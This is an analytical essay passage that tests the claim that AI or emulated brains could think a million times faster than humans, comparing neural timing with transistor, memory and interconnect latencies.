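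The rule was first used to argue against the view that thought works by manipulating symbols, as conventional programs do. Chater and Oaksford quote a reply from two philosophers who held that view, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the rule excludes only the idea that the brain implements its programs in the way an electronic computer does, which they considered absurd. Their reply is a fair defence of symbols, since a parallel machine could also manipulate them, but it doesn't remove the limit on serial depth.

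Half a second also overstates the time spent thinking, because it includes the time needed to speak or press a button. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) showed people photographs they had never seen before, each for only 20 milliseconds, and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. Participants had to respond only if the picture contained an animal. They were right 94 percent of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. But the electrical signals for pictures with and without animals began to differ after only about 150 milliseconds, so by then the brain had done enough visual processing to tell them apart.

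In those 150 milliseconds, the signal probably goes from the retina through a series of visual areas to the temporal lobe, where neurons respond to whole objects. A common estimate is that the route has about ten stages, which would give each stage about 15 milliseconds. A neuron firing at 100 Hz can emit only one or two spikes in that time. According to *Ultra-Rapid Categorisation of natural scenes does not rely on colour cues* (Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe, 2000), this is why Thorpe's team argued that the processing must run essentially straight through, with little time for later areas to send signals back to earlier ones.

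Monkeys are faster still, with a median reaction time of 290 milliseconds on a version of this task and close to 90 percent of responses correct. VanRullen cites recordings in which object-selective neurons in monkeys respond within about 100 milliseconds of seeing a picture, compared with 150 to 170 milliseconds for the corresponding signals from the human scalp. Ten stages in 100 milliseconds would average 10 milliseconds each.

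Counting stages can still understate how much happens in sequence. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) analysed a network of model neurons connected in loops, which retrieves a stored memory as its neurons influence one another. They found that fast recognition is compatible with this kind of feedback, because each neuron begins to affect the others as soon as it fires, and many are already close to threshold when the input arrives. If real neurons behave this way, a 15-millisecond stage might contain several rounds of quick exchanges between neighbouring cells, with no exact number of steps to count.

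### Do brains use the fewest possible steps?

Cannell draws a much stronger conclusion from the speed of vision. People and other primates recognise objects and perform other complex tasks in between 100 milliseconds and a second. A group of neurons takes about 10 milliseconds to collect a few spikes and pass on the result, so the brain has time for between a dozen and a hundred steps. Cannell infers that the brain's circuits use close to the minimum number of steps for such tasks. The cortex learns to see with the same general machinery it uses for everything else, so Cannell extends this from vision to thought in general. The fastest possible minds would then have to be brain-like, and no superintelligence could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware.

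This is consistent with the million-fold claim, since an artificial brain on fast enough hardware could still be a million times faster than a biological one. But it limits how much a better design could add to its speed, because a mind that already takes the fewest possible steps can speed up only by taking each step faster.

The inference is plausible for vision. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (2001), Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues gave people three weeks of practice with a set of photographs and found that they categorised new ones as fast as the familiar ones. They concluded that the visual system has a number of stages "that cannot be compressed". Artificial networks also give some support. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorted photographs into a thousand categories, had eight layers of artificial neurons, about as many as the brain has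 stages. We would expect this similarity if the task needs roughly that many steps, although neither case proves that fewer wouldn't be enough.

Even in vision, the time depends on the task. In *Interaction of top-down and bottom-up processing in the fast visual analysis*, Delorme, Rousselet and colleagues (2004) asked 14 people to spot either animals or one particular photograph they already knew. They recognised the known photograph 30 to 40 milliseconds faster. The animal task may also be unusually easy to do quickly. When Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe removed the colour from the pictures, people's accuracy fell only from about 93 to 91 percent, and their fastest responses were no slower. Colour information reaches the cortex about 20 milliseconds later than the coarse black-and-white signal, so the quickest decisions probably don't wait for it. Speed on this task is therefore weak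 evidence of how fast people make judgments that need more than an early, rough version of the picture.

Slow reasoning is a much harder case for Cannell. At 10 milliseconds a step, someone who works on a mathematical proof for an hour goes through 360,000 steps. Many of those steps go to failed approaches, rereading and recovering forgotten results, and the evidence from vision doesn't suggest that 360,000 is near the minimum. Chess is a clearer example. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A machine that examined thirty moves at once could do the same analysis in far fewer sequential steps.

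Cannell partly concedes this, accepting that brains are probably inefficient at tasks such as multiplying large numbers, and explicitly leaves out the efficiency of the many-step methods people use to discover theories or design algorithms. Those methods are most of what people have in mind when they imagine a superintelligence doing centuries of research. Cannell's evidence therefore supports a claim about quick, well-practised perception, but the conclusion about the fastest possible minds goes well beyond it.

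### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister show that human performance falls far short of what neurons can deliver, which we wouldn't expect if slow neurons were what made thinking slow. They measure performance by how much information a person's actions convey, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. A good typist copying English text produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second.

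Other skills give similar numbers. A competitor who set a record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying its arrangement takes 65 bits, so the competitor took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds managed about 18 bits a second. The full list runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a round figure for quite a wide range.

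The nervous system handles far more than this. The light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cortical neuron, firing a few times a second, conveys about 10 bits a second, as much as the entire person. That looks high for a typical neuron, which would convey only about a third of a bit a second at Lennie's average firing rate and 2 bits a spike. Even at that lower rate, about thirty of the cortex's 19 billion neurons would match a person's output.

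So the speed of neurons can't be what limits people to 10 bits a second. The limit seems to depend more on how the brain organises its work. Our senses process a huge number of signals in parallel, but deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. People given two tasks at once delay the second until they finish the first, and at a party they can follow only one conversation. Zheng and Meister find no convincing explanation for this. A shortage of neurons is an unlikely reason, because a realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex.

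A copied brain would keep this limitation. If it ran a thousand times faster, it would produce about 10,000 bits a second but still follow one conversation at a time. The finding matters more for minds that engineers design from scratch, since a mind that could pursue many lines of thought at once might far outperform a person even if its parts were no faster. It would also reach an answer sooner on problems like the chess example.

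Bits per second is a poor measure of how much thinking someone does, though. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits with the move, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, however hard the position. A 100-megabit-per-second home internet connection carries information ten million times faster than a typist, but that doesn't mean it thinks ten million times faster.

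### The effect on the speed-up factor

The best single estimate for one stage of processing in the cortex is probably about 10 milliseconds. This includes the main delays: the signal travelling along the axon, crossing the synapse and bringing the next cell to threshold. Thorpe's experiment suggests a similar value of 15 milliseconds. Bostrom's 5 milliseconds is only two or three times shorter, even though it comes from a peak firing rate, which has little to do with how long a stage takes.

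Some purposes call for a different value of the neural step. Exchanges between neighbouring neurons may take only a few milliseconds, and those between hemispheres may take 20 or more. A digital simulation that reproduces spike timing to the nearest millisecond must finish at least one round of calculation per millisecond of brain time, so its neural step is a millisecond or less.

The table fixes the machine step at 1 microsecond, the time Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a thousand operations in a row, so that only the neural step varies. In practice the machine step would change too, since imitating one synapse takes less work than imitating a whole stage of vision. The table includes the average gap between spikes only to show how misleading a firing rate can be, because no other neuron has to wait that long.

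| What counts as one neural step | Duration | Speed-up factor with a machine step of 1 microsecond |
|---|---|---|
| Delay at a synapse | 0.5 ms | 500 |
| Width of a spike | 1 ms | 1,000 |
| Full recovery after a spike | 4 ms | 4,000 |
| Gap between spikes at 200 Hz | 5 ms | 5,000 |
| One stage of cortical processing | 10 ms | 10,000 |
| One stage in the animal-spotting task | 15 ms | 15,000 |
| Membrane time constant, upper value | 20 ms | 20,000 |
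| Crossing between hemispheres at 5 m/s | 20 ms | 20,000 |
| Average gap between a cortical neuron's spikes | about 6 seconds | about 6 million |

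## How many steps in a row does a neuron's work take in electronics?

The computing time in the speed-up formula depends on how many operations a machine must perform one after another to do a neuron's work, and how long each one takes. A single transistor can switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second, but one switch does very little of that work. Dividing Bostrom's neural step of 5 milliseconds by a picosecond gives a factor of five billion, which therefore overstates the speed-up.

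### From switches to arithmetic

Chips combine transistors into gates, small circuits that each perform one logical operation. A common type, the NAND gate, has four transistors and outputs a 0 only if both its inputs are 1. It takes roughly 10 picoseconds to respond, longer than a lone transistor, because it has to charge the wires and other gates connected to its output. At 3 GHz, a clock cycle lasts about 330 picoseconds, so a signal can pass through a chain of 20 or 30 gates in one cycle, which is enough to add two whole numbers.

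Multiplication usually takes several cycles. Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks*, timed it on two graphics chips, the kind of processor that runs most AI systems. They used long chains of calculations, each needing the previous result. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers and adding a third took 4 cycles on both chips, or about 2 nanoseconds. With 64-bit numbers, the operation took 8 cycles on the H100, a data-centre chip, and 64 on the RTX 5080, a gaming chip with very few circuits for numbers of that size. So the time an operation takes depends on which circuits the designers included, as well as on the speed of the transistors.

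Clock rates have risen little since the mid-2000s, from just under 4 GHz for the fastest desktop processors to about 6 GHz today, mainly because faster switching produces more heat. Transistors are still shrinking, but Hiramoto and Wakabayashi report in *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology* that transistor speed is improving more slowly than before. The estimates below assume a cycle of 1 nanosecond (1 GHz). For a 5 GHz chip, the speed-up factors would be five times larger.

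### Total work and serial depth

A cortical neuron may have 10,000 synapses. Adding up 10,000 inputs takes 9,999 additions, so a single adder that did one per nanosecond would need about 10 microseconds. With 5,000 adders, a machine could add all the inputs in pairs at the same time, leaving 5,000 sums. It could then add those in pairs to leave 2,500, and so on until one total remained. This takes the same 9,999 additions but finishes in 14 rounds, and that number of rounds is the serial depth.

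Doubling the number of inputs doubles the work but adds just one round. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews calculations for human neurons with as many as 30,000 inputs. Adding up that many inputs would take 15 rounds.

The simplest widely used model of a spiking neuron keeps track of one number, the cell's voltage. At each time step, the machine calculates

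**new voltage = fading factor × old voltage + sum of the strengths of the active synapses**

If the new voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. A dedicated circuit could do the whole update in 17 cycles: one to pick out the synapses that have just received a spike, 14 to add up their strengths, one to add what remains of the old voltage, and one to compare the result with the threshold. The circuit can multiply the old voltage by the fading factor during the additions. An update therefore takes about 20 nanoseconds, rounded up.

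If each update covers 1 millisecond of brain time, computing alone would allow a speed-up of 50,000 times. Many simulations use steps of 0.1 milliseconds to time spikes more precisely, which would lower the speed-up to 5,000 times. A more abstract machine might need only one such sum for each 10-millisecond stage of cortical processing, so it could reach 500,000 times, but it would no longer reproduce the timing of individual spikes.

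Better adders would reduce the delay. Much of the time in an addition is spent carrying digits, and the circuits inside ordinary multipliers already put off most of the carrying until the end. A tree of adders built this way might finish in a few nanoseconds, so a speedup of a few hundred thousand times is conceivable for this very simple neuron, even with 1-millisecond updates.

### The thousand-operation argument

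Yudkowsky and Soares get their factor of 10,000 by allowing far more than 17 steps. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* derives the figure starting from a crude model in which every neuron is either firing or not at each moment. A machine could use transistors to record which neurons are firing and hard-wired circuits to work out which will fire next. It would run at about the speed of its transistors. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably wouldn't be accurate enough to do a brain's work, since real spikes rise and fall at different speeds. It also couldn't learn, because its rules would be fixed.

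They therefore suppose that representing how strongly one neuron is spiking takes hundreds of transistors, which have to change state 1,000 times in series for every spike. This might be necessary if a pulse met 999 influences along its route and each one changed how the pulse responded to the next.

The microsecond that Yudkowsky and Soares allow is in effect a thousand clock cycles, which is more than the term "transistor operations" suggests. It is enough time for 250 of the multiply-and-add operations that Jarmusch and colleagues timed, each waiting for the one before. A thousand gates switching in a row would take only about 10 nanoseconds, and if that were the allowance, the speed-up factor would be a million.

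Their estimate covers only the information that a spike passes on. It leaves out both a full simulation of the neuron and the computation that decides whether the neuron spikes. The second omission is large, because most of a neuron's work is combining thousands of inputs into that decision, while the spike itself is nearly the same every time.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists have no agreed figure for the decision. The two would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand transistor flips in series, because biology tends to compute in parallel. They are right about the simple neuron above, whose 17 cycles amount to at most about 500 gates in a row. Allowing another thousand cycles for the decision would only halve their factor, to 5,000.

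### The dispute that followed

The passage drew sharp criticism online after the book came out. Critics said that a spike involves far more computation than 1,000 transistor operations. Some thought that counting sequential operations at all was a mistake and that total computing power was a better guide to what an AI can do.

Defenders replied that only operations in series limit speed. One said that a 16-bit multiplier contains about 5,000 gates, or 20,000 transistors, but takes only around eight cycles to multiply. One critic had accepted that AIs could think much faster than people but had called the transistor argument invalid. This critic withdrew the objection after a defender reached a similar conclusion from the power density of chips and brains. Another reader thought the withdrawal was a mistake. This reader argued that even at one arithmetic operation per synapse, a spike would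 take about 1,000 arithmetic operations, each much larger than a transistor operation, and that the true total might be in the billions.

The critics are right about the total amount of work. At Lennie's average firing rate, a neuron spikes about once every six seconds, and in that time each of its 10,000 inputs delivers about one spike. Adding those spikes to a running total takes 10,000 additions. A 16-bit adder has around 450 transistors, so the additions alone involve several million transistors for each spike the neuron emits. A machine that recalculated the full sum every millisecond would raise that to as many as 27 billion.

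But the defenders are right about speed, because those billions of operations don't add to the 17 cycles of an update if they happen in parallel. The book's wording was easy to misunderstand, since most readers would take a thousand transistor operations to be a total.

The defence assumes that the machine has enough hardware to do all the parallel work at once. In the extreme case, every synapse has its own adder and a memory for its strength, which together take about 550 transistors. Bostrom's figures of 100 billion neurons and 5,000 synapses per neuron imply 500 trillion synapses. A machine with separate circuits for all of them would need more than 3 million chips with as many transistors as an H100, which has 80 billion. If 1,000 synapses shared each adder, the number of adders would fall a thousandfold, but an update would take about a microsecond and the speed-up factor would drop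 from 50,000 to about 1,000.

Sharing an adder adds much less delay if the machine can skip silent synapses. At Lennie's average rate, 10,000 inputs deliver only one or two spikes per millisecond between them, so a single adder per neuron could usually keep up, though it would fall behind when many inputs arrive at once. The machine would still have to store all 500 trillion synapse strengths and fetch the right ones in time, and the fetching delay counts as data-moving time.

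### A neuron as a deep network

So far these estimates have treated a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs, but real dendrites do more than that. Many of their synapses have NMDA receptors, channels that let current through freely only when the surrounding stretch of dendrite is already excited. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can therefore amplify each other.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a neuron, based on a large cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed the model random inputs and recorded its spikes. Each network then had to predict from the recent inputs whether the model would spike in a given millisecond. A network with seven layers, each 128 units wide, did this well, and they concluded that seven layers were necessary.

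They later revised that number. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints the final version of the study, which used more than 200 hours of simulated activity. The team trained 75 networks of different sizes on this neuron and found good fits with five to eight layers. One hidden layer was enough when they removed the NMDA receptors, and a single artificial unit was enough for a simple neuron that only adds up its inputs. The seven-layer network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model, partly because it used graphics chips.

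The team measured accuracy as the probability that the network would rate a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random millisecond without one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.9911. Because spikes are rare, a high score can still allow many false ones. For a neuron that fires once a second, false alarms in just 0.2 percent of milliseconds would add two spurious spikes for every real one. The study also tested one neuron at a time, so it does not show how a brain made of such imitations would behave.

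Beniaguev describes the depth as an upper bound, since a smaller network might do as well if the training could find it. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues reported such a network in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). They used the same data, with 1,278 input channels, to train a recurrent network that has only one hidden layer per time step and carries about 20 memory values forward from one millisecond to the next. It reached the same standard of accuracy with about 50,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million for the earlier design. A variant that grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed only about 8,000.

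Both designs need fairly few steps in a row. In the seven-layer network, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. Even if a unit had to add up all 1,278 inputs for each of the last 153 milliseconds, the longest history the network uses, the adder tree would have only 18 levels. With the multiplication and the function, a layer takes about 25 cycles, and the whole network takes fewer than 200. The recurrent network needs about 40 cycles per update, because it has fewer layers and fewer numbers to add. At one update per millisecond of brain time, the speed-up is about 5,000 times for the seven-layer network and 25,000 times for the recurrent one.

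So even this complicated neuron needs well under a thousand cycles per update, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's guess about the part of the problem they set aside. But they allow 10 milliseconds for one spike, and a machine that updates every millisecond has to repeat the calculation ten times in that period.

Human neurons are probably harder to imitate. Shapira and colleagues report that networks need more layers to match human cells than rat cells at the same accuracy. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, trained a three-layer network on each of 24 neuron models and scored a neuron as more complex the worse the network did. An abstract of the same research, *what makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the high scores of human cells mainly to their larger and differently branched dendrites and to their NMDA receptors. The effect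 on speed is probably small, because each extra layer adds only about 25 cycles. If a human neuron needed 14 layers, the factor of 5,000 would be halved.

A more complex neuron may not need more layers. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes whole networks built from the recurrent neuron. The researchers make each neuron more capable by giving it more memory values, but its update still has one hidden layer, and nearly all the added work is parallel.

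There is also evidence that most neurons behave more simply than the layer 5 model. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, found that a model that ignores interactions between a neuron's inputs explained most of the variability in neurons' activity in several brain regions and species. This doesn't contradict the deep-network result, because a neuron may be capable of complicated responses that it rarely uses. A faithful copy of a brain might still need to reproduce the variability that the simpler model doesn't explain.

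### Detailed models and Amdahl's law

The imitation networks are shortcuts for models that divide a neuron into hundreds or thousands of small compartments and calculate the voltage in each one. *A GPU-based computational framework that bridges neuron simulation and artificial intelligence* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) uses a time step of 0.025 milliseconds for such models, so a program must solve the neuron's equations 40,000 times for each second of brain time.

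Only part of the work in each solution can be done in parallel. Each compartment's membrane currents can be calculated independently, but the voltages depend on one another because current flows between neighbouring compartments. The standard method works inwards from the tips of the dendrites to the cell body and back out, and it can't process a compartment until it has finished the ones before it.

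Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes the consequence. If a fraction p of a program's running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Suppose 90 percent of a program's work can run in parallel. Spreading that part over 100 processors would make the program about 9 times faster. An unlimited number of processors would make it only 10 times faster, because the other 10 percent would still take as long as before.

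Zhang and colleagues found a limit of this kind when they worked out the best possible way to divide the standard method among parallel processors. In a small example with 15 compartments, four processors cut the number of steps from 14 to 5. In six realistic neuron models, 16 processors cut it to between 7 and 10 percent of the original. Using more than 8 or 16 processors per neuron made no further difference.

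As a rough estimate, a model with 1,000 compartments would need up to 100 steps inwards and 100 back out. If each step takes ten cycles, one solution takes 2 microseconds and covers 25 microseconds of brain time, a speed-up factor of only about 12. Other ways of solving the equations need fewer steps in a row but more work in total, so 12 isn't a hard limit. Analog chips like BrainScaleS avoid the problem because the currents in their circuits settle without any calculation.

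The table compares these estimates. It counts only computing time, assumes a cycle of 1 nanosecond, and gives every neuron its own hardware.

| What the machine computes | Brain time covered | Cycles in a row | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum and threshold | 1 ms | about 20 | 50,000 |
| Recurrent network of Spieler and colleagues | 1 ms | about 40 | 25,000 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's allowance for a spike | 10 ms | 1,000 | 10,000 |
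| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 1 ms | about 200 | 5,000 |
| Detailed model with 1,000 compartments | 0.025 ms | about 2,000 | about 12 |

Which row applies depends on how much of a neuron's detail matters for thinking, which nobody knows yet. To run a million times faster than a brain, a machine that updates once per millisecond of brain time would have 1 nanosecond for each update. The simple neuron might come close to that with specialised adders. The recurrent network would have to complete each of its 40 steps in 25 picoseconds, enough time for two or three gates to switch. Several of those steps are parts of multiplications.

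## How much time is lost in moving data?

The speed-up factors in the last table leave out the time a machine takes to fetch synapse strengths and send spikes between neurons. On today's hardware, moving this data usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

Signals in a computer spend very little of their time travelling on a clear path, and only there do they have the speed advantage that makes this the easiest part of the million-fold claim to defend on paper. Light in glass fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second, which is 1.7 million times faster than a spike in the fastest human nerve fibres and 20 million times faster than one at 10 metres a second.

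### Wires and memory

A wire inside a chip is so thin that its electrical resistance slows the signal. The far end switches only after enough charge has flowed through the wire. Doubling the length doubles both the resistance and the charge needed, so the delay becomes four times as long. Designers therefore break long wires into short pieces with amplifiers between them. As a rough textbook figure, a signal then covers a millimetre in 50 to 100 picoseconds, or 10 to 20 million metres a second. That is at most a tenth of the speed of light in fibre, but a million times faster than a spike at 10 metres a second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* quotes a journalist who in 2012 considered copper wiring a bigger challenge than shrinking the transistors.

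Even at this speed, a signal crosses a 3-centimetre chip in 2 or 3 nanoseconds. Reading from memory takes much longer. In *What happens when a GPU reads memory*, Finn traced a single read through an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics chip. The processor first checks a cache, a small, fast memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. It compares the requested address with the labels on four slots, and if one matches, the data arrives after 15 nanoseconds, or 40 clock cycles. If none matches, the processor translates the program's address into a physical one and sends the request through a switching network to one of 36 sections of a larger cache shared by the whole chip. If the data is there, the read takes 127 nanoseconds.

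If the data isn't there either, the request goes to a separate memory chip. That chip opens a row of tiny capacitors, amplifies their charges into clear ones and zeros, and sends the bits back a few at a time. The round trip takes 255 nanoseconds. About 2 percent of reads take up to 210 nanoseconds longer, because the capacitors leak and the chip sometimes has to pause to recharge them. The memory is only a few centimetres from the processor, and a signal on a clear path could get there and back in about a nanosecond, so nearly all the delay comes from looking things up, switching and waiting.

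Data-centre chips are no quicker. An H100 takes 17 nanoseconds to read from its nearest cache, 145 from the shared cache and 353 from main memory, according to *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100* (2026). Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200* found that the newer B200's main memory responds more slowly than that of the H100 or the older A100. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies, joined together, and its read time depends on which die the memory is attached to. In *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured about 552 cycles for memory on the near die and 920 for memory on the far one, which is about 280 and 460 nanoseconds at roughly two cycles per nanosecond.

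The trend goes back further. *DGNA* (2026) reports main memory latencies of 385 or 546 cycles on the A100, depending on location, and 554 or 728 on the H100. The H100's cycles are shorter, so the increase in nanoseconds is smaller. Even on a single die, reads from the shared cache took between 222 and 339 cycles in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026), depending partly on which of the chip's 142 processing units made the request.

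These tests use a chain of reads in which each one supplies the address of the next, so the chip can't start a read early. In ordinary work, a graphics chip switches to other tasks while it waits for data, which raises throughput but doesn't speed up a chain of dependent steps.

A processor can sometimes save time by fetching data before it is needed. In *NVIDIA Vera*, Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026) tested a new server processor that remembers sequences of addresses and fetches the later ones early when a sequence repeats. Its reads were faster than its caches alone would make them. A spiking network benefits less from this, since a different set of neurons fires each time. A machine that read all its synapses in a fixed order could fetch ahead perfectly, but it would have to move far more data.

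### From chip to chip

A brain's worth of synapses won't fit on one chip, so many results have to cross from one chip to another. Moving data takes time even within a single processor package. Moore and colleagues timed messages between cores, the independent processing units of a server chip. On an AMD chip that groups its cores in eights, a message took about 27 nanoseconds within a group and 130 to 244 between groups. On Vera, which has all 88 cores on one die, a message between any two cores took at most 77 nanoseconds.

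In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) measured delays between current NVIDIA data-centre chips connected by fast links within a rack. A chip takes 0.79 microseconds to write a value into another chip's cache. The paper focuses on all-reduce, an operation that adds up partial sums held on different chips and gives every chip the total. A simulated brain would need something similar whenever a neuron's synapses are spread over several chips. Shen and colleagues calculated that all-reduce takes at least 1.4 microseconds on this hardware, the time for one write to another chip and two trips to the shared cache. With four chips, their software took 2.37 microseconds, compared with 11 for an older standard method.

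Much of the delay in ordinary systems comes from software. *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) describes one arrangement in which a program queues a description of each transfer, and a second program keeps checking the queue and passes the work to the network hardware. Sending just 8 bytes to a chip in another server took 13 to 31 microseconds, depending on the method. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) reports 2 to 4 microseconds for 512 bytes within a server and 16 to 20 between servers.

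Messages between servers also pass through network switches. Techzine's *Broadcom launches Tomahawk Ultra with 250ns network latency* describes a fast switch from 2025, and Broadcom (2026) gives latencies of 210 to 260 nanoseconds for its individual ports. According to The Next Platform's *Broadcom Tries To Kill InfiniBand And NVSwitch With One Ethernet Stone*, a switch for the InfiniBand network already took only 300 nanoseconds in 2001. Since then, the throughput of a port has risen a hundredfold, from 8 to 800 gigabits a second, while latency has hardly changed. The switch is also only one part of a message's path, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom's Open Ethernet Fabric*.

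The table converts these delays into speed-up factors, assuming that a neural step takes 10 milliseconds and that the machine waits for the delay once per step and does everything else instantly.

| Source of delay | Latency | Highest possible speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest cache on a graphics chip | 15 to 20 ns | 500,000 to 650,000 |
| Neighbouring core in a group of eight | 27 ns | 370,000 |
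| Shared cache on a graphics chip, near part | 130 to 190 ns | 50,000 to 80,000 |
| One fast network switch | about 250 ns | 40,000 |
| Main memory of a graphics chip | 255 to 460 ns | 22,000 to 39,000 |
| Write to another chip in the rack | 0.79 µs | 13,000 |
| Adding up a total across four chips | 2.37 µs | 4,200 |
| Small message to another server | 13 to 31 µs | 300 to 800 |

None of these allows a millionfold speed-up. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a single read from the H100's main memory would seem to take a third of a second.

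The limits are ten times lower for a digital copy that updates every millisecond of brain time. The recurrent network of Spieler and colleagues needs about 40 nanoseconds of computing per update, which allows a speed-up of 25,000 times. Waiting for one read from the H100's main memory would cut that to about 2,500. If each update also had to add up inputs across four chips, the speed-up would fall to about 360. A message between servers would add another 16 microseconds and reduce it to about 50.

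These delays are for general-purpose machines, and special hardware can be much faster. The link that Heinemann and Schemmel tested in simulation takes only 16 nanoseconds per hop, but no hardware can send data faster than light.

### How large can the machine be?

A signal between distant brain regions typically takes about 10 milliseconds. A machine running a million times faster has 10 nanoseconds for the same trip, and in that time light travels 3 metres in a vacuum or 2 metres in fibre. If half the time goes on computing and switching, the distance in fibre falls to 1 metre. Simulated neighbouring neurons, whose biological counterparts have a delay of 1 millisecond, would have to be within 30 centimetres of each other in a vacuum, or 20 in fibre.

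These limits still leave a lot of room. A sphere 2 metres across has a volume of about 4,200 litres, roughly 3,000 times that of a human brain. The 20-centimetre limit applies only to neurons that are close together in the brain, about a millimetre apart if an unmyelinated axon joins them, so the machine can spread local circuits out by a factor of 200.

Hardware that can hold the synapses is already close to this size. AI Impacts estimates that the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses. With a rounder figure of 100 trillion and one byte for the strength of each, the machine needs 100 terabytes of memory. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) gives the memory of a B200 chip as 192 gigabytes, so 521 chips would be enough. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a liquid-cooled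 rack that has 72 chips of the same family in 18 computing trays, plus 9 trays of switches. At that density, the 521 chips would fill just over seven racks.

A row of eight racks is about 5 metres long. Light in fibre takes 25 nanoseconds to travel that far, so distance alone would limit the speed-up to 400,000. The real limit for such a machine is much lower, because writing to another chip takes 790 nanoseconds even within one rack. Light travels nearly 160 metres through fibre in that time.

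One byte per synapse is a low estimate, though. Unless the wiring is built into the hardware, the machine must also record which neuron each synapse belongs to, and identifying one of 20 billion neurons takes 35 bits, or more than four bytes. Existing simulations also use far more hardware than eight racks. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team in Jülich scaled up a spiking network to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as the human cortex has, on a supercomputer with thousands of graphics chips. If 50 metres of fibre connect two chips in such a machine, a signal between them takes at least 250 nanoseconds, so a 10-millisecond delay can't shrink by more than a factor of 40,000.

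### How many bytes a second?

Each time a spike reaches a synapse, the machine has to look up that synapse's strength. AI Impacts multiplied its estimate of the number of synapses by an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and got between 18 trillion and 640 trillion of these events a second. If we take a middling value of 100 trillion (10¹⁴) and store each strength in one byte, a machine running a million times faster than the brain must read 10²⁰ bytes a second.

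A B200 can read 8 terabytes a second from its main memory, according to the GPU Glossary, so a million-fold speed-up would take 12.5 million of them. With AI Impacts' range, the number would be between about 2 million and 80 million. The 521 chips that can hold the synapses could read fast enough to run at only about 42 times human speed, even if the machine read only the synapses that had just received a spike. A B200 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, so a machine that read every synapse at every 10-millisecond step would run at less than half human speed.

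If the synapses were spread over 12.5 million chips, each chip would hold only 8 megabytes, leaving its main memory almost empty. That data would fit in the B200's shared cache, which holds 126 megabytes. Chips and Cheese measured a read speed of 21 terabytes a second from this cache when the data stays within one half of it. Reading from the cache instead of main memory would reduce the number of chips to about 4.8 million. Bigger memories wouldn't reduce the number, because it depends on how fast each chip can read.

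Real programs do considerably worse than one byte per event. AI Impacts chose its measure to match a supercomputer test that counts how many connections a computer follows per second in a huge random network. The record was 23 trillion when AI Impacts wrote, and NVIDIA has since reported 410 trillion with 8,192 H100s, which is within the estimated range for a brain. On this measure, computers already handle about as much traffic as a brain running at normal speed, or about four times as much on the middle estimate.

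But those H100s can read about 27 petabytes a second from memory between them, or 67 bytes for every connection followed. At the same efficiency, a million-fold speed-up would take about 2 billion H100s. The test may be harder than simulating a brain, because many of the brain's connections are local, unlike those in a random network. Even so, the result suggests that 12.5 million chips is optimistic for this kind of hardware.

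Traffic between distant brain regions is a much smaller problem. In 2011, Cannell estimated it at around 100 gigabits a second. This is plausible, because the cortex's 19 billion neurons produce about 3 billion spikes a second at Lennie's average rate, and identifying the neuron that sent each spike takes 35 bits, for a total of 106 gigabits a second. Running a million times faster would raise Cannell's figure to 100 petabits, or 12.5 petabytes, a second. The links in the rack of 72 chips carry 130 terabytes a second in total, so about 96 racks could handle the traffic, though they wouldn't fit within 2 metres.

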